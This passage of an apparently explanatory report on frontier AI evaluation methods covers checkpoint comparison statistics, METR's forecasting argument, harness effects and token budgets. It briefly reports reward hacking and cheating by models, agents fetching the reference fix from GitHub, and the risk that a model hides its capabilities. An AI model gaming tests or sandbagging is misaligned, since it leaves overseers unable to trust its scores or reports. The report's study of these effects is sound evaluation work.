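2. Count the ways to choose which 9 of the 20 attempts succeed. There are C(20,9) = 167,960, and all are equally likely if the checkpoint makes no difference.
3. For each number k, count the ways in which k of the successes fall among the first checkpoint's ten attempts. This is C(10,k) × C(10,9−k).
4. Add up the counts for every split that is no more likely than the observed one.
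5. Divide by 167,960 to get the p-value.

| Successes for first checkpoint (k) | Successes for newer checkpoint | Number of ways |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 450 |
| 2 | 7 | 5,400 |
| 3 (observed) | 6 | 25,200 |
| 4 | 5 | 52,920 |
| 5 | 4 | 52,920 |
| 6 | 3 | 25,200 |
| 7 | 2 | 5,400 |
| 8 | 1 | 450 |
| 9 | 0 | 10 |

The test is two-sided, so it also counts splits that favour the first checkpoint. The rows for 0 to 3 and 6 to 9 add up to 62,120, and 62,120 / 167,960 ≈ 0.37. Two equally good checkpoints would therefore differ by at least this much in more than a third of such comparisons.

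These runs alone cannot establish that the checkpoints differ or that they are equal. With ten attempts each, the test can detect only very large differences. Given 3 successes in 10 attempts in April, the newer checkpoint would have needed 9 of 10 to bring p below 0.05, since 8 of 10 gives 0.07. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, UK AISI would need roughly 50 attempts per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

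A second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial systems, provides some further evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The first checkpoint had never finished it, though UK AISI didn't state how many attempts that checkpoint made. If the first checkpoint also made ten, the Cooling Tower results alone give p = 0.21, and an exact test that combines the two simulations gives about 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual 0.05 threshold.

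UK AISI concluded that later iterations of a model can meaningfully change estimates of frontier capability. The Cooling Tower result supports this without a significance test, since one valid completion is enough. It is less certain that the extra training made the difference, because the first checkpoint got stuck on ordinary computer systems within the simulation and might have got through with more attempts.

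### When a result carries over to an untested version

Developers change their models too often for evaluators to repeat every test on every version, so evaluators sometimes have to infer how an untested version would perform. A model usually keeps an ability after a little more training, and one successful run on the new version can confirm this. It is harder to infer that the new version still lacks an ability, because the extra training is meant to make the model more capable. For that inference to hold, the tested version must fall short of the dangerous level by a margin too large for measurement error and plausible improvement together to close.

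METR made an argument of this kind in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report. It had earlier judged that "incremental development" beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to produce AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, or AI that can acquire resources and evade shutdown by itself. METR defined incremental development as an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no meaningful risk-relevant change to the model's architecture or affordances (the means of action available to it, such as tools and access to other systems).

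In the new report, METR first considers whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fits that description. It measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which was in line with the trend. The 95% confidence interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so the uncertainty was much larger than the change. But METR noted that errors in different models' estimates are highly correlated because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which makes the comparison more reliable than the interval suggests.

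METR also concluded that the architecture, affordances and training incentives had not changed in risk-critical ways. Training matters because a model could learn to hide what it can do, and a low score would then be weak evidence that it lacks a capability. METR asked OpenAI for assurances on this and related points, and OpenAI replied that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or put direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. OpenAI also said that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and that it didn't rely on the model for critical safety work. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

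METR then forecast how far OpenAI's models might progress in six months. It repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of plausible starting points and growth rates, projected each one forward, and took the 97.5th percentile as a worst case. This gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR judged that most reasonable projection methods would stay below 20 hours. It considered even 20 hours too low for either danger, because agents do worse in messy real-world settings than on tests and would need to be far more reliable.

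The argument is sound if its premises hold, but some of them are hard to check. METR said it could not rule out an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in training compute, either of which could break the trend. The company under evaluation gave the assurances and also had the right to review and approve the report. METR said this review did not change its conclusions.

Later measurements do not settle whether the forecast was right. In June 2026, shortly after the six months had ended, METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is below the worst case. That estimate counts attempts at cheating as failures. The estimate is more than 270 hours if they are counted as successes and 71 hours if they are discarded. METR considers none of these figures robust.

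### How small changes add up

A more basic problem is that METR's definition of incremental development depends on how much the new model has improved, which an evaluator can learn only by testing it. METR recognised this circularity and said it would define future assessments by inputs, such as elapsed time or growth in compute.

A definition based on improvement can also fail when developers apply it repeatedly. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max raised the time horizon by about 18%. Twelve steps of that size would take it from 2 hours 42 minutes to just over 20 hours, but comparing each version only with the one before it would miss this because no single step would look alarming. An evaluator can avoid the problem by comparing every new version with the last one that had a full evaluation, and by giving that evaluation an expiry date, such as METR's six-month limit.

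Changes between versions can be large. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) asked 20 models to review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Each model rated papers from 1 to 4, with 3 or 4 counting as acceptance. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%, a difference of 52 percentage points (95% confidence interval 45 to 58). Opus 5.5 rejected 95 papers that Opus 4.6 had accepted, and accepted none that Opus 4.6 had rejected.

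The share of papers accepted fell by 53 percentage points between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, on 60 papers. Guo treats these as successive versions of one line, but their names suggest different products, so the Opus comparison is cleaner.

Ordinary run-to-run variation can't explain changes this large. When Guo reran the same models on a sample of about 24 papers, the verdict changed on between one and five of them. The prompt doesn't explain the changes either. When both Opus versions were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, they still differed by 79 points on that sample.

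Guo also tested the Opus versions in between. On the smaller sample, the acceptance rate was 82% for Opus 4.6, 46% for 4.7, 54% for 4.8, 17% for 5 and 12% for 5.5. Two large drops account for nearly all of the change, so the results are better evidence that one small change doesn't guarantee another than that small changes add up. The rate rose 8 points from 4.7 to 4.8, then fell 37 points from 4.8 to 5.

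These results provide little evidence about whether METR's argument holds for capabilities. Reviewing a paper is a judging task, and Guo switched off web search and file tools, so none of the models acted as agents. A stricter reviewer also isn't necessarily more or less capable. On another 57 papers, Opus 4.6 and 5.5 largely agreed about which were better, with a correlation of 0.73 between their rankings, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 points.

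The study applies more directly to agentic evaluations that use a language model to judge the runs. A new version of the judge changes the scoring rule r, so an agent's score can change even if its weights don't. METR used a monitor built on GPT-5 to look for reward hacking by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. The reviewers checked only flagged runs, so a version of the monitor that flagged fewer runs could have produced a higher estimate.

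### Deciding when to test again

Developers can retest at stages of development, as OpenAI did with o1 by running evaluations throughout training and a final round before launch. This works only if the published results come from the final round or the developer reports how that round differed. Apart from any legal duty to reassess a changed model, METR's premises suggest more specific triggers for retesting. A result for one version becomes doubtful when the developer changes the architecture, gives the model new tools or permissions, or trains it in a way that might hide its abilities. It also becomes doubtful when training compute grows faster than forecast or the forecast period ends.

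A full evaluation may be unnecessary after a minor change. The developer could instead run a fixed set of automatically scored tasks on both the tested checkpoint and the final weights, with the same harness and budget. The comparison needs enough runs to detect a meaningful change, and the Mythos Preview results show that ten runs per version can be too few. If the scores differ clearly, the evaluator has reason to repeat the slower tests, such as expert review of transcripts.

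Rules that apply only at public release miss models that a company is already using internally. METR allowed for this in its forecast by assuming OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR now recommends that developers share evidence about their internal use of AI, including incidents and how much AI is speeding up their research.

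## How much the harness changes the score

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for it on the game-based test ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is neutral between providers, and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the score to compare with those of other models, but 99.9% is the relevant lower bound for a claim about what Astra can do.

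Some other harness changes have moved scores by almost 50 points, and others by too little for the evaluators to detect. Both results can be correct because the effect depends on the model, the tasks and the harnesses compared.

### What each part of a harness can change

The tool interface determines which actions a model can take and how it must request them. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks and scored the finished files from 0 to 100. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, averaged 65.1 in a harness called OpenCode and 25.9 in one called Goose. One reason was that it kept trying to call a tool named "read" or "read_file", which Goose doesn't have. Other models opened text files through Goose's command line instead.

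Yao and colleagues inspected 261 of Qwen's Goose runs and found calls to missing tools on 33 tasks. Even if all 33 would otherwise have earned full marks, those calls explain only about 13 of the 39 points. In some other runs, Qwen made the key decisions but, instead of carrying them out, kept reconsidering the details.

Removing tools doesn't always change the score much. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and in a separate test removed the command line. Both times, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on 45 hard SWE-bench tasks, presumably because the remaining tools could do the same work. An extra tool can also produce invalid successes. In their early runs, the agents had web access, and in 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the developers' own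 fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

Context management controls what the model can still see late in a long run. OpenAI's playbook for third-party evaluations reports that compaction preserved relevant context in GPT-5.5's long runs and raised its performance. In mini-SWE-agent, which has no compaction, a full context window ended 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 runs on the hard tasks, compared with at most one in Claude Code or OpenCode. But most of those overflows happened on tasks that Qwen also failed in the other two harnesses, so preventing them would have added little to its score.

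Compaction can also do damage. Yao and colleagues found that in 38 of 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the Nanobot harness, compaction replaced tool results with a notice before the model had seen them.

Harnesses also differ in how they handle responses that reach the length limit. Claude Code prompts the model to continue, while OpenCode does not. On a larger set of 445 SWE-bench tasks, 34 of Qwen3.8-27B's OpenCode runs ended with a cut-off response, and 33 of those failed. With this model, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, which is close to the share of runs it lost this way. Liu and Han then ran 73 affected tasks twice at each of two limits. Successes rose from 86 out of 146 at the lower limit to 99 at the higher one, which is consistent with cut-off responses lowering the score but is not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

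Some harnesses make the model write a plan before it acts, or check its work before it submits. This can catch a misunderstanding early, but it can also commit the model to a bad plan. Simply telling a model to be careful may have little effect. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing instructions to write tests changed success rates by at most 2.6 points. Rombaut suspects a harness has more effect when it runs the tests itself and acts on the results, but did not measure this.

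Retries let a run continue after a failed tool call or a dead end. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, built three harnesses for SWE-bench tasks. The minimal one never retries and can't recover from errors. The fullest one repeats failed tool calls, checks each step, looks for loops and can go back to any of the last ten saved states. Each of three models had a solve rate 8.5 to 13 percentage points higher in the fullest harness than in the minimal one. Retries explain only part of this gain, since the fullest harness also compresses the context and simplifies the tool descriptions.

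The stopping rule determines which unfinished runs count as failures. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared Terminus-2, a general harness that offers only a command line, with model developers' harnesses, such as Codex and Claude Code. On matched tasks, 42% of runs timed out in Terminus-2 and 26% in the developers' harnesses. More time would not necessarily have turned those timeouts into successes. When Liu and Han gave Qwen3.8-27B a longer time limit in OpenCode, all the timeouts disappeared, but the number of successes changed by only one.

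### Three harnesses on GAIA

To isolate the effect of the harness, Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran the same models on the same questions in three harnesses. Starace pre-registered the study, which means publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. The harnesses were:

- **ReAct**, the standard loop in UK AISI's testing software, in which the model alternates between thinking and acting.
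- **Planner-actor-rater**, in which the same model plans the work, carries it out with tools, and then judges whether the answer needs more work.
- **Planner-executor**, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt.

Five models each attempted 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions three times in each of three harnesses. Of the 6,255 planned runs across these 15 combinations of model and harness, 5,907 finished without a technical error. GAIA's official scorer marked the answers.

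A single defect caused most of the errors. Anthropic's API began returning an error code that the company's own published software library could not interpret, which ended 314 runs, all of them with Claude models in the two planning harnesses. The table shows Level 2 accuracy with those runs counted as failures and, in brackets, with them excluded.

| | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Best minus worst, in points |
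|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) | 14.0 (27.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) | 9.7 (22.1) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) | 20.2 (26.2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 |

Starace's headline result is the 28-point gap for Opus 4.7. Of the model's 258 Level 2 runs in planner-actor-rater, 180 were correct and 43 hit the defect. The score is 69.8% (180/258) if those 43 runs count as failures and 83.7% (180/215) if they are left out. The defect did not affect ReAct, so the gap is 14 or 28 points, depending on which score is used.

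The smaller figure is based on assuming that none of the 43 runs would have succeeded, and the larger on assuming that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. The second assumption may be too generous, because the defect tended to arise in runs long enough for compaction to have removed earlier web addresses from the history, and those runs probably involved harder questions than average. If all 43 had succeeded, the gap would have been 31 points.

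Neither figure measures the effect of planning alone, because the harnesses had different tools. ReAct kept its original command line, Python and a web browser that the agent navigates page by page. The two planning harnesses had a search tool instead of the browser, plus a text editor. Starace had planned to give all three the same tools, and acknowledges that any comparison with ReAct mixes the effect of planning with the effect of the tools. Opus's Level 2 scores on the two planning harnesses, which had the same tools, differed by only 4 points with the runs affected by the defect included and 1 point without them.

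That choice affected other models more. Haiku 4.5 scored 20 points higher in planner-actor-rater than in planner-executor, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 points lower. Both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. The structure of the loop can therefore change scores considerably even when the tools are the same, but which structure is better depends on the model.

Starace had also planned to leave reasoning mode on, but ran every model with it off to control costs. This keeps the comparison between harnesses fair but makes it less relevant to normal use. A model that reasons before it acts already does some planning, so a planning harness might add less. Liu and Han found signs of such an interaction on the 45 hard SWE-bench tasks. Turning reasoning off lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, while its scores in Claude Code and OpenCode rose by 2 to 3 points, an increase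 that could easily be noise.

Starace predicted a gap of at least 10 points for some model at Level 1, and Haiku's 23-point gap confirmed this. Starace also predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Excluding runs affected by defects, this held among the Claude models at Level 1, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not at Level 2, where they were 26, 22 and 28. A predicted advantage for planner-executor on questions with attached documents did not appear, though only 16 questions had an attached document.

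A small gap between the best and worst harness is hard to interpret. The gap can't be negative, so chance alone will produce a positive one among three equally good harnesses. Starace calls GPT-5.5 a borderline case because the confidence interval for its 6-point gap excludes zero, but an interval for this statistic would almost always exclude zero. The direct comparison of GPT-5.5's best and worst harness has an interval from −2 to 13 points, which is compatible with no difference.

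### Large and small effects on other tests

The largest gaps tend to involve a harness poorly suited to the task or the model. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, ran models on a short version of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, which Yang and colleagues designed for this kind of task, and in its own generalist harness. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist harness, GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points.

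Score gaps are usually smaller when both harnesses suit the task. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in SEAL, a standardised harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues take both figures from a page by Morph, a software vendor. They also cite Epoch AI's finding that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

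Opus 4.5 scored 95% on CORE-Bench with Claude Code, a less restrictive harness. The change of harness accounts for only part of the rise to 95%, because the grading and tasks changed too.

METR found no significant gain from Claude Code or Codex over its own harnesses. This is evidence that a developer's product doesn't always elicit much more capability from a model than a competent general harness does. The result doesn't rule out a moderate gain, because METR's time-horizon estimates have wide confidence intervals.

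Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small differences between harnesses. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. Pass rates ranged from 48% to 50% for Qwen and from 38% to 46% for MiniMax. With one run per combination of model and harness, even the 8-point gap was barely distinguishable from chance. Their breakdown of outcomes lists slightly fewer solved tasks than these pass rates imply for four of the six combinations, which would make the largest gap 10 points.

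The table collects some of these results. Each row keeps the model and tasks fixed.

| Model | Test | Harnesses compared | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | SWE-bench Verified Mini | SWE-agent and a generalist harness | nearly 48 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Harness-Bench, general tasks | OpenCode and Goose | 39 |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | Provider Adapter and Standard | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GAIA Level 2 | planner-actor-rater and ReAct | 14 or 28 |
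| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | Claude Code and SEAL | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Harbor-Index | Codex and Terminus-2 | 8.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Terminal-Bench Pro | OpenCode and Goose | 8 |
| Nine other models | Harness-Bench, general tasks | best and worst of seven | 5.0 to 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | SWE-bench Verified, 445 tasks | best and worst of three | about 2 |

### Comparing a harness swap with a rerun

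Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs per combination. Liu and Han cite a study in which the best and worst of ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6 points. A 5-point gap between two harnesses could therefore be due to run-to-run variation alone.

Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated runs with nothing changed. For any two runs, they measured the share of tasks that passed in one and failed in the other. On the 45 hard tasks, the median share was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a change of harness and 26% for a change of model.

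The pass rates suggest that the changed outcomes didn't all favour one harness, which equal shares alone can't rule out. Over four models and the larger task set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. On the hard tasks, each of the three harnesses came first for some models.

With the same shares, a test of 45 tasks can detect only large gaps between harnesses. If 13% of the tasks change between two runs, about six change. McNemar's exact test uses only those six and gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, assuming each task was equally likely to pass under either harness. If all six pass under the same harness, the gap in pass rates is 13 points and p = 2 × (1/2)^6 = 0.03, which is only just significant. If five do and one doesn't, the gap is 9 points and p = 0.22, which is far from significant.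 With 445 tasks, Liu and Han calculate that a test would detect a gap of about 5 points four times in five.

A single run can mislead, even on a large test set. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap in that run alone. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

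Harnesses can also differ in how many tokens they use, though the largest published estimate of the difference is doubtful. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Their figures for Goose and Qwen imply about 13,500 tokens per run, or 750 per turn. That seems too low for a harness that resends the conversation to the model at every turn, since even mini-SWE-agent's fixed instructions take about 800 tokens. Goose's count may leave out the resent text. Vats and Golev list token accounting as one possible cause of the difference but consider the ratio robust. In Yao and colleagues' tests, OpenCode used only 1.3 times as many tokens per task as Goose (331,000 versus 249,000).

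Liu and Han found smaller differences in price. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost 3 to 4 times as much per run as the cheapest, but for Claude Opus 5.5 it cost only 8% more. The extra spending on GLM produced no detectable improvement.

### Why the findings differ

Whether the harness or the model matters more depends on which models and harnesses a study includes. Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in both Terminus-2 and its developer's harness. Their regression, which adjusted for the difficulty of each benchmark, estimated a gap of 0.451 between the best and worst models and 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses, a ratio of 5.2. The models ranged from the small, cheap GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so a wide gap between models was to be expected.

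Zhang and colleagues chose three models because they were close together on a public leaderboard, and tested them with harnesses that ranged from deliberately minimal to elaborate. The table gives their results on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, averaged over two runs.

| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% |
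| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Average | 53.2% | 58.0% | 63.2% | 58.1% |

The harness averages span 10 points and the model averages span 1.8, so the harness range is about 5.5 times the model range. Shi and colleagues found nearly the reverse ratio, but the two results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues argue that harness differences often match or exceed model differences among comparable frontier models on long tasks. Their grid supports this claim for close models and very unequal harnesses, but it provides little evidence about a choice between two mature products.

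Averages can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of the harness depends on the model. Yao and colleagues measure it by comparing each score with the one expected if model and harness effects simply added up:

interaction = score − model's average − harness's average + overall average

In Starace's two planning harnesses at Level 2, with defect-hit runs counted as failures, Haiku scored 42.6% in planner-actor-rater and 22.5% in planner-executor, while Gemini scored 75.2% and 86.0%. Planner-actor-rater leads by less than 5 points on average across these two models, but Haiku scored 20.1 points higher in it and Gemini 10.8 points lower. If model and harness effects simply added, Haiku would have scored 34.9% in planner-actor-rater, nearly 8 points below its actual score, and Gemini would have scored nearly 8 points above its actual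 score. Starace's statistical test across all five models showed that harness effects differ between models, with p below 0.0001 however the analysis treated the defect.

Training is one likely source of interactions. A model trained on records of work in a particular harness learns that harness's tools and conventions. Liu and Han cite a study in which such models lost as much as 29 points when moved to another harness, while the untuned models varied far less. This could explain why GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did better in their developers' harnesses on Harbor-Index, Shi and colleagues' set of 82 difficult tasks. GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3, which ran in Claude Code instead of a harness of their own, each did better in Terminus-2, but only by one or two tasks.

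Sometimes a low score is caused by the adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark. Liu and Han cite a test in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. Someone who saw only the first score might blame the harness, or even the model, for a fault in the adapter.

Task choice and settings can also reverse a result. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, in two runs each, but by under 2 points on the other 445. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode ranked last of three harnesses in Liu and Han's study, on the larger SWE-bench set, but first of seven in Yao and colleagues' study, on general tasks. The two studies also set different limits on response length. Yao and colleagues used the maximum each model supports, which should have prevented many of the cut-off responses that hurt OpenCode in Liu and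 Han's study.

### Whether rankings survive a change of harness

Large differences between models usually remain when the harness changes. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in each of three harnesses, while no other model they ran in all three solved more than 27. On Harbor-Index, the top five models ranked in the same order in Terminus-2 as in the alternative harnesses. Starace also cites a study of 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations in which rankings stayed stable even as scores became harder to predict.

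Rankings of models with close scores are less reliable. In Yao and colleagues' general tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven harnesses, but five different models came second in those six. Kimi K3 was third in OpenCode and ninth of ten in Claude Code. On GAIA Level 2, GPT-5.5 led in ReAct and Gemini 3.1 Pro led in planner-executor. In planner-actor-rater, either Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 led, depending on whether the runs affected by defects were counted.

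Some apparent reversals are noise. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses and found that the models' order changed in six of nine cases. Three of those six depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 runs. Yao and colleagues ran each task only once per combination of model and harness, so many of their second places could also change on a rerun.

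Mixing results from different harness setups can reverse a ranking that holds under each setup. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on Harbor-Index by 28.0% to 20.7% when each ran in its developer's harness, and by 19.5% to 15.9% when both ran in Terminus-2. But a leaderboard that listed GPT-5.5 in Terminus-2 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, its developer's harness, would put Opus ahead by 20.7% to 19.5%.

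## Token budgets, repeated attempts and scoring rules

Two evaluators who use the same model and harness can still get different scores if one lets the agent work for longer. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives an example from The Last Ones, the institute's simulated network attack. No model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. If UK AISI had set the limit at 10 million, it would have recorded no completions, and readers might have concluded that no model could finish the attack.

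### Reading a curve of score against budget

A budget curve shows the score at every budget up to the largest one tested. Researchers at UK AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, drew such curves for 12 models on seven benchmarks, though not every model took every benchmark. This doesn't require a separate run for each budget. The evaluator gives the agent a large budget and notes how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. For N runs scored as success or failure,

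S(t) = (number of runs that had succeeded by token t) / N

Suppose five runs have a limit of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 2, 4 and 9 million tokens, and two fail. The score is 20% at 2 million tokens, 40% at 4 million and 60% at 9 million. An evaluator who stopped every run at 5 million would have reported 40%. This assumes the agent would have worked the same way with a smaller budget, which may be wrong if it is aware of its limit and paces itself.

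If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, more tokens would probably have brought more successes. The final score is then a lower bound that a bigger budget would be likely to raise. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth by comparing the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

g = [S(limit) − S(limit/2)] / log10(2)

The result, g, is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 63% at 10 million has g = 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points. They treat anything below 1 point as a plateau. By that standard, all six models they tested on Terminal-Bench were still improving at 10 million tokens, and all ten models on UK AISI's shorter hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million.

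The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off on The Last Ones. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got stuck early in the attack, while Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

A curve can also flatten because the harness stops the runs. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment, a second model ended a run when the agent submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. When agents got no feedback on SWE-bench Pro, 92% of runs ended this way and 8% used up their tokens. The flat end of that curve is therefore weak evidence about what an agent would do if something pushed it to try a new approach.

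The budgets also allow less work than their size suggests, because they count the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. The harness resends the history at every step, so an agent whose prompt averages 100,000 tokens uses 10 million in about 100 steps.

### How much a larger budget adds

The gain depends on the benchmark and the starting budget. The table gives the average gains that McFadyen and colleagues found across six models when the budget rose from the largest that evaluators usually allow to the largest tested.

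| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

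The FrontierMath figure is rough because the test had only 12 problems, so each is worth more than 8 points. Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. UK AISI also reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two tests by about 25%. These findings are compatible because most of the improvement came before the usual upper limits. HealthBench's usual budget, by contrast, is tiny, yet using 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference.

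OpenAI reports that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million also improved performance in UK AISI's simulated attacks, by up to 59%, and that performance was still increasing at 100 million. OpenAI does not say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. On The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, a relative gain of 59% would take an agent from 10 steps to about 16, while a gain of 59 percentage points would add about 19 steps. The relative reading seems more likely, because even the first Mythos Preview checkpoint, which averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens, would have had to average about 3 with 10 million to gain 19.

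Small token budgets lower scores most on long tasks. For each of 289 software and hacking tasks, UK AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared its token count with the time a skilled person needs. Token use grew roughly as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off runs on the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a time horizon. UK AISI estimated that the best models could complete two-hour hacking tasks 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14-hour tasks at the same rate with 50 million.

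Newer models also tend to gain more from large token budgets, so the choice of budget affects comparisons between generations. For models released over the past year, UK AISI's fitted trend in hacking time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator who tracks progress only at a small budget may therefore underestimate how quickly models are improving as well as how capable they are.

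### Reasoning effort

Some evidence seems to point the other way. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared a higher reasoning setting with a lower one, or with none, for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini. They write in the abstract that more reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but their results are weaker than that. Accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and higher in the other 15.

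Most of these were single runs, so chance alone would have raised or lowered many scores. If extra reasoning made no difference and there were no ties, 21 or more of the 36 would come out lower about one time in five. Ties would make such a count more likely. The result is good evidence that these settings did not reliably improve scores, but poor evidence that extra reasoning lowered them.

The setting's name also describes the test poorly. For Anthropic's models, "high" meant 4,096 reasoning tokens, the default in the software that Kapoor and colleagues used to call them. OpenAI does not disclose what its own settings mean. McFadyen and colleagues kept the limit at 16,000 reasoning tokens per call and varied the budget for the whole run. More steps can help an agent even if thinking longer before each one does not.

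### At least one success, or success every time

An evaluator can also use a token budget for several separate attempts and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k suits an attacker who needs to break in only once, while pass^k suits a company whose agent must handle every customer correctly. With k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

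If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

At a success rate of 5%, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%. The chance that two given attempts both succeed is 0.25%.

In practice evaluators don't know p, so they estimate both statistics from a larger number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of m runs, the standard estimates consider every way of picking k of those runs:

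pass@k = 1 − C(m−c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

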